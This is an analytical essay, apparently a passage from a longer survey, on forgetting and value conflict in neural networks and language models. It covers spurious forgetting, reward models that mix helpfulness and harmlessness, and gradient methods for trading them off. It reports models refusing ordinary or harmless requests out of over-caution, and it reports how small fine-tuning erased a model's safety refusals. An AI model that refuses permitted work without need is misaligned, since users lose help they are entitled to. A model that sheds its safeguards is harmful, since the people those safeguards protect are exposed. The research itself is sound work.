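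A network can also improve on forgotten items when it relearns something else. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. But improvement on untrained items is not always evidence of a memory. Suppose a toy unit with three inputs has learned to output 1 for the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and training on a new item then cuts both outputs to 1/3. Retraining on the first pattern alone raises the output for the second to 2/3. A fresh unit with all its weights at 0 would reach 1/2 on the second pattern after the same training, because the two patterns overlap, so only the remaining 1/6 comes from what the original unit had kept.

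### Rats and two delays

French and Ferrara (1999), in *Modeling time perception in rats*, trained 15 rats with a delay before food of 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. On 15% of trials no food came, and the time at which the rats pressed fastest showed when they most expected it. The rats relearned the 40-second delay as slowly as a new one, which makes them the hardest case for anyone who thinks old learning always survives. An earlier study had switched rats back and forth repeatedly and found no real improvement in how fast they adjusted.

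The same rats then had 25 sessions with the two delays mixed at random. Their pressing developed two peaks, near 8 and 40 seconds, and afterwards they could switch quickly between the delays. In French and Ferrara's network simulation of the rats, the hidden representations of the two delays overlapped 2.4 times as much after sequential training as after mixed training.

French and Ferrara suggest, as one reasonable interpretation, that each new delay had overwritten the last. Another is that the rats remembered 40 seconds but needed many trials to accept that the rule had changed, because nothing signalled the change. Mixed training taught them that either delay could apply, so they may have accepted later changes sooner. Savings cannot distinguish between these explanations. It might be better to leave the rats alone for several weeks after the 8-second training and then test them without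 food. If a peak near 40 seconds returned, the old memory must have survived.

### Facts that come back

Researchers can run cleaner tests on language models because they can control a model's training data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

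To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. When they did this straight after the collapse, the model answered nearly all the test questions correctly. When they did it at the end of training on the new people, the model still answered 96% correctly. It could not have worked out one invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it must have kept the facts. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the new training disrupted the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task but left most of the knowledge intact.

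Palit and colleagues found that a model partly recovered old facts without any retraining on them. The model first learned about two groups of invented people, A and B. Group A's hometowns and other details came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. The model then learned about new people whose details all came from B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

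The collapse happened because questions such as "What is the hometown of this person?" produce similar activity inside the model whoever the person is. Training that favours B's cities for new people therefore favours them for everyone. Suppose the model scores the correct city for someone in group A at 5, the other cities in A's half at most 3, and those in B's half at 2. If training adds 4 to every city in B's half, those cities will score 6 and the model will choose one of them. The correct city still has the highest score in its own half, so the information is hidden but not lost.

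The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the model rescales its internal activity to a fixed size. If the activity specific to one person has size 3 and the shared shift has size 4 at right angles to it, the total is 5, so the specific part shrinks to three fifths of the total after rescaling. This shrinking helps the model learn at first, because the specific activity for new people points to wrong answers. Once the model has learned those people individually, the shift also weakens the activity that gives their correct answers. Further training then reduces the shift, which lets the model recall the old facts about group A.

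To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the model's output scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to individual facts. The same training run therefore caused two kinds of forgetting, a quick and reversible loss of access and a gradual erosion.

They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a much smaller relative of the model that lost refusals after mathematics training. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when it learned random details about invented people. Recall did not recover when it learned which companies made real products, perhaps because the kind of product hints at the kind of company, so the shared shift kept helping. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts but lowered recall of the new ones.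 Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

This is better evidence than fast relearning, because subtracting part of an update can't teach a model facts it no longer has. The collapse also resembles a finding from the human experiments that people learning a second list may suppress the whole set of first-list responses. But people's memories recover with time alone, whereas the model recovered only through more training or the researchers' edit. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model and expect the spontaneous kind of recovery to be weaker with real data.

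### Behaviour from before safety training

Safety training is a form of later learning, so the behaviour it replaced may also survive. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples began with better safety scores, but their scores dropped faster before levelling off, and ended lower. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Scores fell faster at first and more slowly later in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

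Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as a return towards the model's pretrained behaviour and the levelling off as a sign that this return is nearly complete. However, training on unsafe replies would make a model less safe even if no older behaviour had survived, and most learning slows as it nears completion. Extra safety training also led to a worse final score, which is more surprising because one would expect more practice to protect what a model has learned.

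Another experiment used three successive versions of a model, saved during fine-tuning. Later versions were trained on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The later versions had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes substantial, as with losses of 0.159 and 0.202, but in one case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that the model had retained its earlier behaviour.

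Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In it, a disturbance changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. But their theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets together, so it does not directly explain training done in stages.

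### Testing a lost refusal

Zheng and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training cut the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and that training it on ten refusals written by its earlier version brought the score back to about 99%. They count this as spurious forgetting too, but the evidence is weaker than for the biographies, because a model could have learned from a few examples to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, whereas it could not have guessed a stranger's birthday. Mistral learned a similar habit from supervised replay.

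As a control, researchers could give the same ten refusals to a version of the model that had never had safety training. If its score also rose to 99%, the quick recovery would not show whether the old refusals had survived. Researchers could also test for details of the original policy that the model could not guess. For instance, a developer might have trained a model to answer questions about one harmless chemical and refuse questions about another, for reasons that only the developer knew. If retraining on unrelated topics brought back both decisions, the model had probably kept the old policy.

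Competition would also be the likely explanation if refusals returned when researchers changed the prompt or removed part of the weight update, without showing the model any new refusals. Erasure is harder to establish. If the policy has been erased, relearning it should take as long as teaching it to a comparable model that never learned it, none of its unguessable details should return, and neither weight edits nor changes of context should restore it. Even if all these results were found, an untried prompt might reveal the old behaviour.

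Some results support neither explanation. Cao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity after its refusals had weakened. But the model may have learned to recognise harmful topics in pretraining, before it learned to refuse them, and a model can recognise a harmful request without having a tendency to refuse it.

### What replay restores

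If a model has kept its old policy, a few replayed examples may bring it back, even for decisions the examples don't cover. If the policy is gone, the model has to learn a new one from the examples, and their mistakes and omissions become part of the new policy. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that both can happen, since distillation largely kept Llama's old way of refusing, while supervised replay seemed to create a new one.

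Even when old information survives, replay may not make it fully usable. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) studied image-recognition networks trained on a series of tasks. It measured forgetting both in the networks' answers and in their internal representations, using a simple classifier to test whether the representations still distinguished the old classes. A small store of old images protected the representations, but protecting the answers took a much larger one, and the gap closed only when the networks replayed nearly all the old data. Many different boundaries can separate a few stored images perfectly, and the one a network learns may misclassify many other images from the same classes.

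The biography model showed a similar gap. Replaying 20% of the old questions during later training kept its accuracy on the original people at 77%, and replaying half kept it at 81%. Yet the recovery test had shown that the model retained nearly all the facts even without replay.

A restored value may also be easy to lose again. Llama-2's safety score fell to zero and returned to 99% after very little training in each direction. If the model had kept the ability to both refuse and comply throughout, training on the ten refusals only changed which response it gave, and another small set of examples could change it back.

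## Training values together

When a developer mixes examples of two values throughout training, neither value comes last, so the order of training can't explain why one of them ends up weaker.

### Mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on one value alone did much worse than chance (50%) on the other, which means they usually gave the higher score to the reply people had rejected. This is probably because people tend to choose the fuller reply when comparing for helpfulness and the more guarded one when comparing for harmlessness.

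Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned both values, even though the values seem to conflict directly. One dataset contains ordinary requests and the other contains provocations, so the request itself is a context cue. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect classify the request and then score the replies by the matching standard.

Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. In a related experiment, the researchers multiplied the harmlessness loss by 10, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. If the two sets had demanded opposite outputs for the same inputs, extra size would not have helped, just as it would not have helped the toy unit with two targets for one input. So much of the small models' trouble probably came from failing to separate reasonable requests from harmful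 ones.

Bai and colleagues also mixed both sets with comparisons of article summaries. Large reward models trained on this mixture did as well as models trained on either kind of material alone, so adding another objective does not necessarily reduce performance.

Early versions of the language models trained against these reward models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Declining risky requests is easier to learn than being useful, and Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

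The harmlessness data contributed to this over-caution, because workers had always picked the worse reply, so the data held few good replies to learn from. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act something like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness requests in reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future. Telling an unhappy user to see a therapist gives them little help and little protection from harm, so harmlessness hardly required this much caution.

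### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova studied the same tension in more detail. They trained six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, as reward models, separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons and both combined. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 54 reward models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

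They tested the models on three public benchmarks and measured how much of the single-value models' behaviour survived in the mixed ones:

retention = (questions that the mixed model and at least one single-value model get right) / (questions that at least one single-value model gets right)

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova see this as evidence of substantial interference between the two values.

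But high retention is hard to achieve. Suppose two single-value models each get 70% of the questions right and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them will be right on 91% of the questions. A mixed model that also gets 70% right, again with unrelated errors, has a retention of only 0.7, although it is as accurate as the other two. High retention is even harder to achieve when the single-value models have opposite tendencies. If one is right exactly where the other is wrong, together they cover every question, and the mixed model needs a perfect score to reach a retention of 1.

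The single-value models come close to this on several tests. The table gives the percentage of questions each kind of model got right, averaged over model sizes and seeds.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy comparisons of ordinary answers | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Tricky comparisons, where the worse answer looks helpful | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
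| Harmful requests from the same test | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Dangerous requests from another test | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |

The third and fourth rows come from XSTest, which tests whether a model can distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. Averaged over these two rows, the helpfulness-only models got 51% right and the harmlessness-only models 52%. The helpfulness-only models nearly always scored the answer above the refusal, and the harmlessness-only models did the reverse. Only the mixed models, which averaged 75%, could distinguish the two kinds of request to any useful degree. Training on both values therefore gave them an ability that neither set had taught alone. Retention doesn't capture this gain because it measures only what the models lost.

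The tricky comparisons had some of the lowest retention, at 0.24 for the version in the table. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust against misleading answers. But the harmlessness-only models chose the better answer in just 18% of the easy comparisons. They may favour whichever answer is less forthcoming, which is the correct one on the tricky test. If so, the mixed models lost this bias rather than a skill.

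Comparing the mixed models directly with the helpfulness-only models shows much less damage. Across the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50.3% and the helpfulness-only models 51.3%.

The losses on harmlessness are more serious. On dangerous requests, the mixed models scored 42%, while models trained only on harmlessness scored 96%. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models' scores rose with size, from 15% at 135 million parameters to 36% at 360 million and 69% at 1.7 billion. On held-out comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data, mixing lowered this family's scores by about six points at the smallest size and one at the largest. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend on the held-out comparisons, but the largest of them has fewer than a billion parameters. Mixing may therefore lower scores less in the much larger reward models that a developer could use.

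### Shared units

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the tension inside the models. For each value, they selected the 10% of hidden units most active on its data. About half of all the units selected in the two single-value models appeared in both sets, compared with 30% for units chosen at random from the same layers. When they switched off these shared units in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the units specific to one value changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

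In another experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the activity of the shared units in a mixed model with activity from the helpfulness-only model, and then with that from the harmlessness-only model. They scored each result +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.5 for shared units and about +0.4 for random ones. They conclude that the shared units hold incompatible representations and that the two values compete for them. On helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04, which is little evidence of conflict.

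Even the result on harmlessness tasks has another explanation. Suppose a unit is active when a refusal is appropriate. It might be active for nearly every request in a model trained only on harmlessness and for almost none in a model trained only on helpfulness. Copying these two patterns into a mixed model would push it in opposite directions, even if the model had been switching the unit on and off correctly. Networks that learned the rules for two gardens needed units that switched on and off in this way. To show that sharing units causes errors, researchers could give each value its own units and check whether the mixed model then makes fewer mistakes.

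### What contradictory labels teach

In some comparisons the conflict is in the labels themselves. Suppose many people see the same request and the same two replies, and a share p of them prefer the fuller one. A reward model predicts this preference with probability P, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. Each person who preferred the fuller reply pushes the gap up by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and each person who preferred the other reply pushes it down in proportion to P. Training settles where these pushes balance:

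p(1 − P) = (1 − p)P

This happens when P equals p. The reward model's formula then gives the best gap between the scores:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

If people are evenly split, the gap is 0 and the reward model scores both replies equally. If 80% prefer the fuller reply, the gap is 1.39, and if 95% do, it is 2.94. Hiring more people only makes the estimate of this share more accurate. A larger reward model can't do better either, because no single gap can match the preferences of people who disagree.

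The share p may also depend on the developer's instructions. If some workers judge only helpfulness and always choose the fuller reply, while the others judge only harmlessness and always choose the guarded one, then p is the proportion of workers assigned to helpfulness. Raising that proportion from 50% to 80% increases the gap from 0 to 1.39 without any change in the workers' opinions.

Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores stayed closer to zero than the single-value models' scores, even when the mixed models ranked the answers correctly. Contradictory labels would have this effect, as would uncertainty about which standard a request called for. Uncertainty may be the more important cause, because the two sets contained different requests.

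Reinforcement learning can turn a small gap in scores into a strong tendency, because it favours the higher-scoring answer even if its lead is tiny, and the penalty for drifting from the original model may do little to restrain it. Bai and colleagues multiplied their measure of drift by only 0.001. If 51% of people prefer the fuller reply, the gap in scores is 0.04. At the mathematical optimum for that penalty, training would multiply the odds of giving the fuller reply rather than the other by e^(0.04/0.001), or e^40. Real training stops long before this point, but it can still make the model do nearly every time what only a narrow majority of the workers preferred.

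### Trade-offs between two scores

A developer can score each value separately instead of combining them into one score. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms for comparing the results. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other achievable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal models. A model on the front can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another.

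Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with several methods. The table shows some of their results on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both, with multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Both, with rescaled gradients | 7.48 | 7.92 |

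The model trained with rescaled gradients scored higher on both values than either the starting model or the one trained with multiple-gradient descent. Its scores rose well above where they began, so the two values have a good deal in common, but neither score reached the level achieved by training on that value alone. The result was better on Bai and colleagues' data, where the model trained with rescaled gradients scored 12.56 on helpfulness, compared with 9.44 for the model trained on helpfulness alone.

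The usual way to train on both values is to follow a weighted sum of their gradients. This can miss a step that would improve both. For example, in a model with two parameters, the direction (1, 1) might improve helpfulness fastest and (−4, 1) might improve harmlessness fastest. The average of these directions is (−1.5, 1). As in the formula for small steps, a step's effect on each value is its dot product with that value's direction. A step along the average therefore improves harmlessness by 7 but worsens helpfulness by 0.5, in units of the step size. A step along (0, 1) would have improved each by 1.

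Multiple-gradient descent finds this better step. It considers every weighted average of the two directions and takes the shortest, which here is

0.8 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (−4, 1) = (0, 1)

As long as both directions contribute, the method improves both values at the same rate. That is a drawback when the model already does well on one value and is far behind on the other. Li and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by its length before combining them. Each value then improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient. The idea is that a value with more room for improvement usually has a longer gradient. In the example, harmlessness now improves about 2.9 times as fast as helpfulness.

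A developer may also care more about one value than the other. The method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the average set by the developer's chosen weights, then searches nearby for the direction that does the most for whichever value would improve least. In the example, with equal weights and a search limited to 40% of the average's length, the direction becomes about (−0.99, 1.51). Helpfulness improves by 0.52 instead of getting worse, and harmlessness still improves by 5.47. Because such corrections can favour a low-ranked value too much, Chen and colleagues cap each value's share of the correction at its chosen weight. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

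All these methods stop helping at a point where no direction improves both values. The two gradients, suitably weighted, cancel there, just as the pulls of old and new material cancel when replay cannot satisfy both. For the toy unit whose single input has targets of 1 and 0, every output between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal. If the unit starts with an output of 1.2, a gradient method can lower it to 1 and reduce both errors. Lowering it further toward 0 reduces the error for one target but increases it for the other. Better gradients can prevent unnecessary losses on the way to the Pareto front, but they can't determine whether the unit should stop at 0.5 or 0.75.

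A Pareto front shows what is possible with particular inputs, answers and measures, so it can move when these change. Adding a third input to the toy unit as a context cue removed the trade-off, because one set of weights could then meet both targets exactly. An apparent conflict between values may therefore come from the training data.

### Prompts that leave little room

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the conflict comes from the prompts. Their experiments on a version of Llama 3 also compare training the values in sequence with training them together. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers and the model's win rate on helpfulness, where the original model counts as 50%. The ranges cover three versions of the training data, for which the researchers picked good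 and bad answers from 16, 32 or 64 attempts at each prompt.

| Training | Harmless answers | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| One value after the other | 97.5–99.8 | 34.4–46.4 |
| Both together | 99.4–99.6 | 53.0–54.4 |

With the same number of attempts, models trained on both values together scored 8 to 19 points higher on helpfulness than models trained on them in sequence, and almost the same on safety. This part of the loss in helpfulness largely went away when the researchers mixed the material, which fits the old account of interference. But even the models trained on both values together scored about 14 points lower on helpfulness than models trained on helpfulness alone, and the order of training cannot explain that gap.

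Huang and colleagues attribute it to prompts that serve only one purpose. Over 30% of the model's answers to prompts from safety data received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 did not raise the ceiling. To fix this, they combine such a prompt with a different kind of request, so that a good answer has to be both safe and useful. For example, a developer might turn a question about making a toxic gas into one about how factory workers can avoid producing it by accident. The method keeps rewritten prompts that draw both safe and unsafe answers from the model, and trains the model to prefer the best safe answer to the worst unsafe one. Huang and colleagues report that this raised the average reward by 4.6% when they trained the values together.

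The improvement suggests that better prompts can reduce the conflict, but I don't think it shows that prompts are the fundamental cause. Sixty-four answers from one model show what that model tends to write, and a thoughtful person might find a safe and useful answer that it never produced. Rewriting a prompt also changes the question, so the model learns from a better example, but users will still send the original request.

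### Conflicts worth keeping

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that discarding every comparison on which the values disagree, to avoid contradictory labels, lowered the average reward. They trained three models on three datasets, with between two and five objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and brevity or length, and the reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

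Their method chooses which labels to buy when labels are expensive. Each label covers one pair of answers and one value. The method estimates how much a label would change the model by multiplying two quantities: the difference between the model's current preference and the preference expected under that value, and how new the resulting change would be compared with the changes from earlier labels for that value. A conflict is informative if its label would change the model in a new way rather than mostly repeat a known disagreement.

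Suppose helpfulness favours the first answer with probability 0.9 and harmlessness favours it with probability 0.1. An indifferent model, at 0.5, differs from each by 0.4. If it moves to 0.9, it agrees with helpfulness but differs from harmlessness by 0.8. It can never be less than 0.4 from both, so there is still something to learn from conflicting pairs until earlier labels have covered them. About 50% to 60% of the pairs the method selected from the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset were conflicting.

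One possible explanation for why a model can learn from conflicting labels is that the two values disagree only about the two answers being compared. Suppose the more helpful answer to a medical question gives a dose without a warning, and the more harmless one gives a warning without a dose. The labels conflict, but together they show that people want both the dose and the warning, and the model can write an answer that includes both. Vu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Reward models supplied their labels and most of their scores, so people might have judged the results differently.

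### Two directions in the weights

Other evidence suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness agree more than results from the early reward models implied. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of each of three language models to prefer more helpful, less helpful, more harmless and less harmless answers, respectively. They subtracted the weights of the less helpful version from those of the more helpful version to get a direction for helpfulness, and did the same with the two harmlessness versions to get a direction for harmlessness.

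The researchers compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. The cosine was between 0.34 and 0.40 in all three models, so moving the weights towards helpfulness also moved them partly towards harmlessness. Adding both directions to a small Llama model raised its helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59.

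This seems to contradict the finding that reward models did worse than chance on the value they hadn't learned. The results differ partly because Bai and colleagues collected the two sets of data from different conversations, whereas Liang and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, which has labels for both values. The directions may also overlap because people judging either value like some of the same things, such as clear writing. The average can be positive even when the values conflict sharply on particular requests. When Li and colleagues used data from the same source, reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone still made harmlessness much worse.

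Some trade-offs remained in Liang and colleagues' models, too. When the researchers added directions for honesty and supportive counselling, the small Llama model's helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67, though it still did better than the original model on all four values.

The training method also affected how cautious the models became. On harmless factual questions, a Llama model had an average refusal score of 0.10 with directions learned through DPO and 0.70 with directions learned through reinforcement learning, on a scale where 1 is a complete refusal. Both methods were supposed to teach the same two values, so harmlessness can't have required most of those extra refusals.

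### A locked car

Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to open a locked car without the key. If an earlier version answered well and the refusals began after a round of safety training, that training may have overwritten the old behaviour. Mixing the earlier examples into the safety training should restore the answer without making the model more willing to help car thieves. If the developer mixed both kinds of examples from the beginning, overwriting is an unlikely explanation.

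The training data may instead contain both answers and refusals to this question, depending on details in the conversation. In one example, a parent has locked the keys in the car with a child inside. In another, the user wants to take a neighbour's car for the night. These demands are compatible, and the model has failed to use the detail that distinguishes them. A larger model might help, as might more pairs of examples that differ only in that detail.

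Without any such detail, people may disagree about the question itself. If 60% prefer full instructions and 40% prefer a refusal, the best-fitting gap in reward between the two replies is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and no training schedule or gradient method will satisfy everyone. But the developer should check which replies people could choose from. If the only options were full instructions and a flat refusal, nobody could choose a reply that suggested calling roadside assistance, finding a spare key or using the manufacturer's app. If nearly everyone prefers that reply, the conflict came mostly from the limited options.

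Some people may still want the model to explain how to work the lock open, because roadside assistance can take hours and most people who ask own the car. Others may think that helping these owners doesn't justify the help it would give a thief. More comparisons would show the developer how many people hold each view, but not which view the model should follow.
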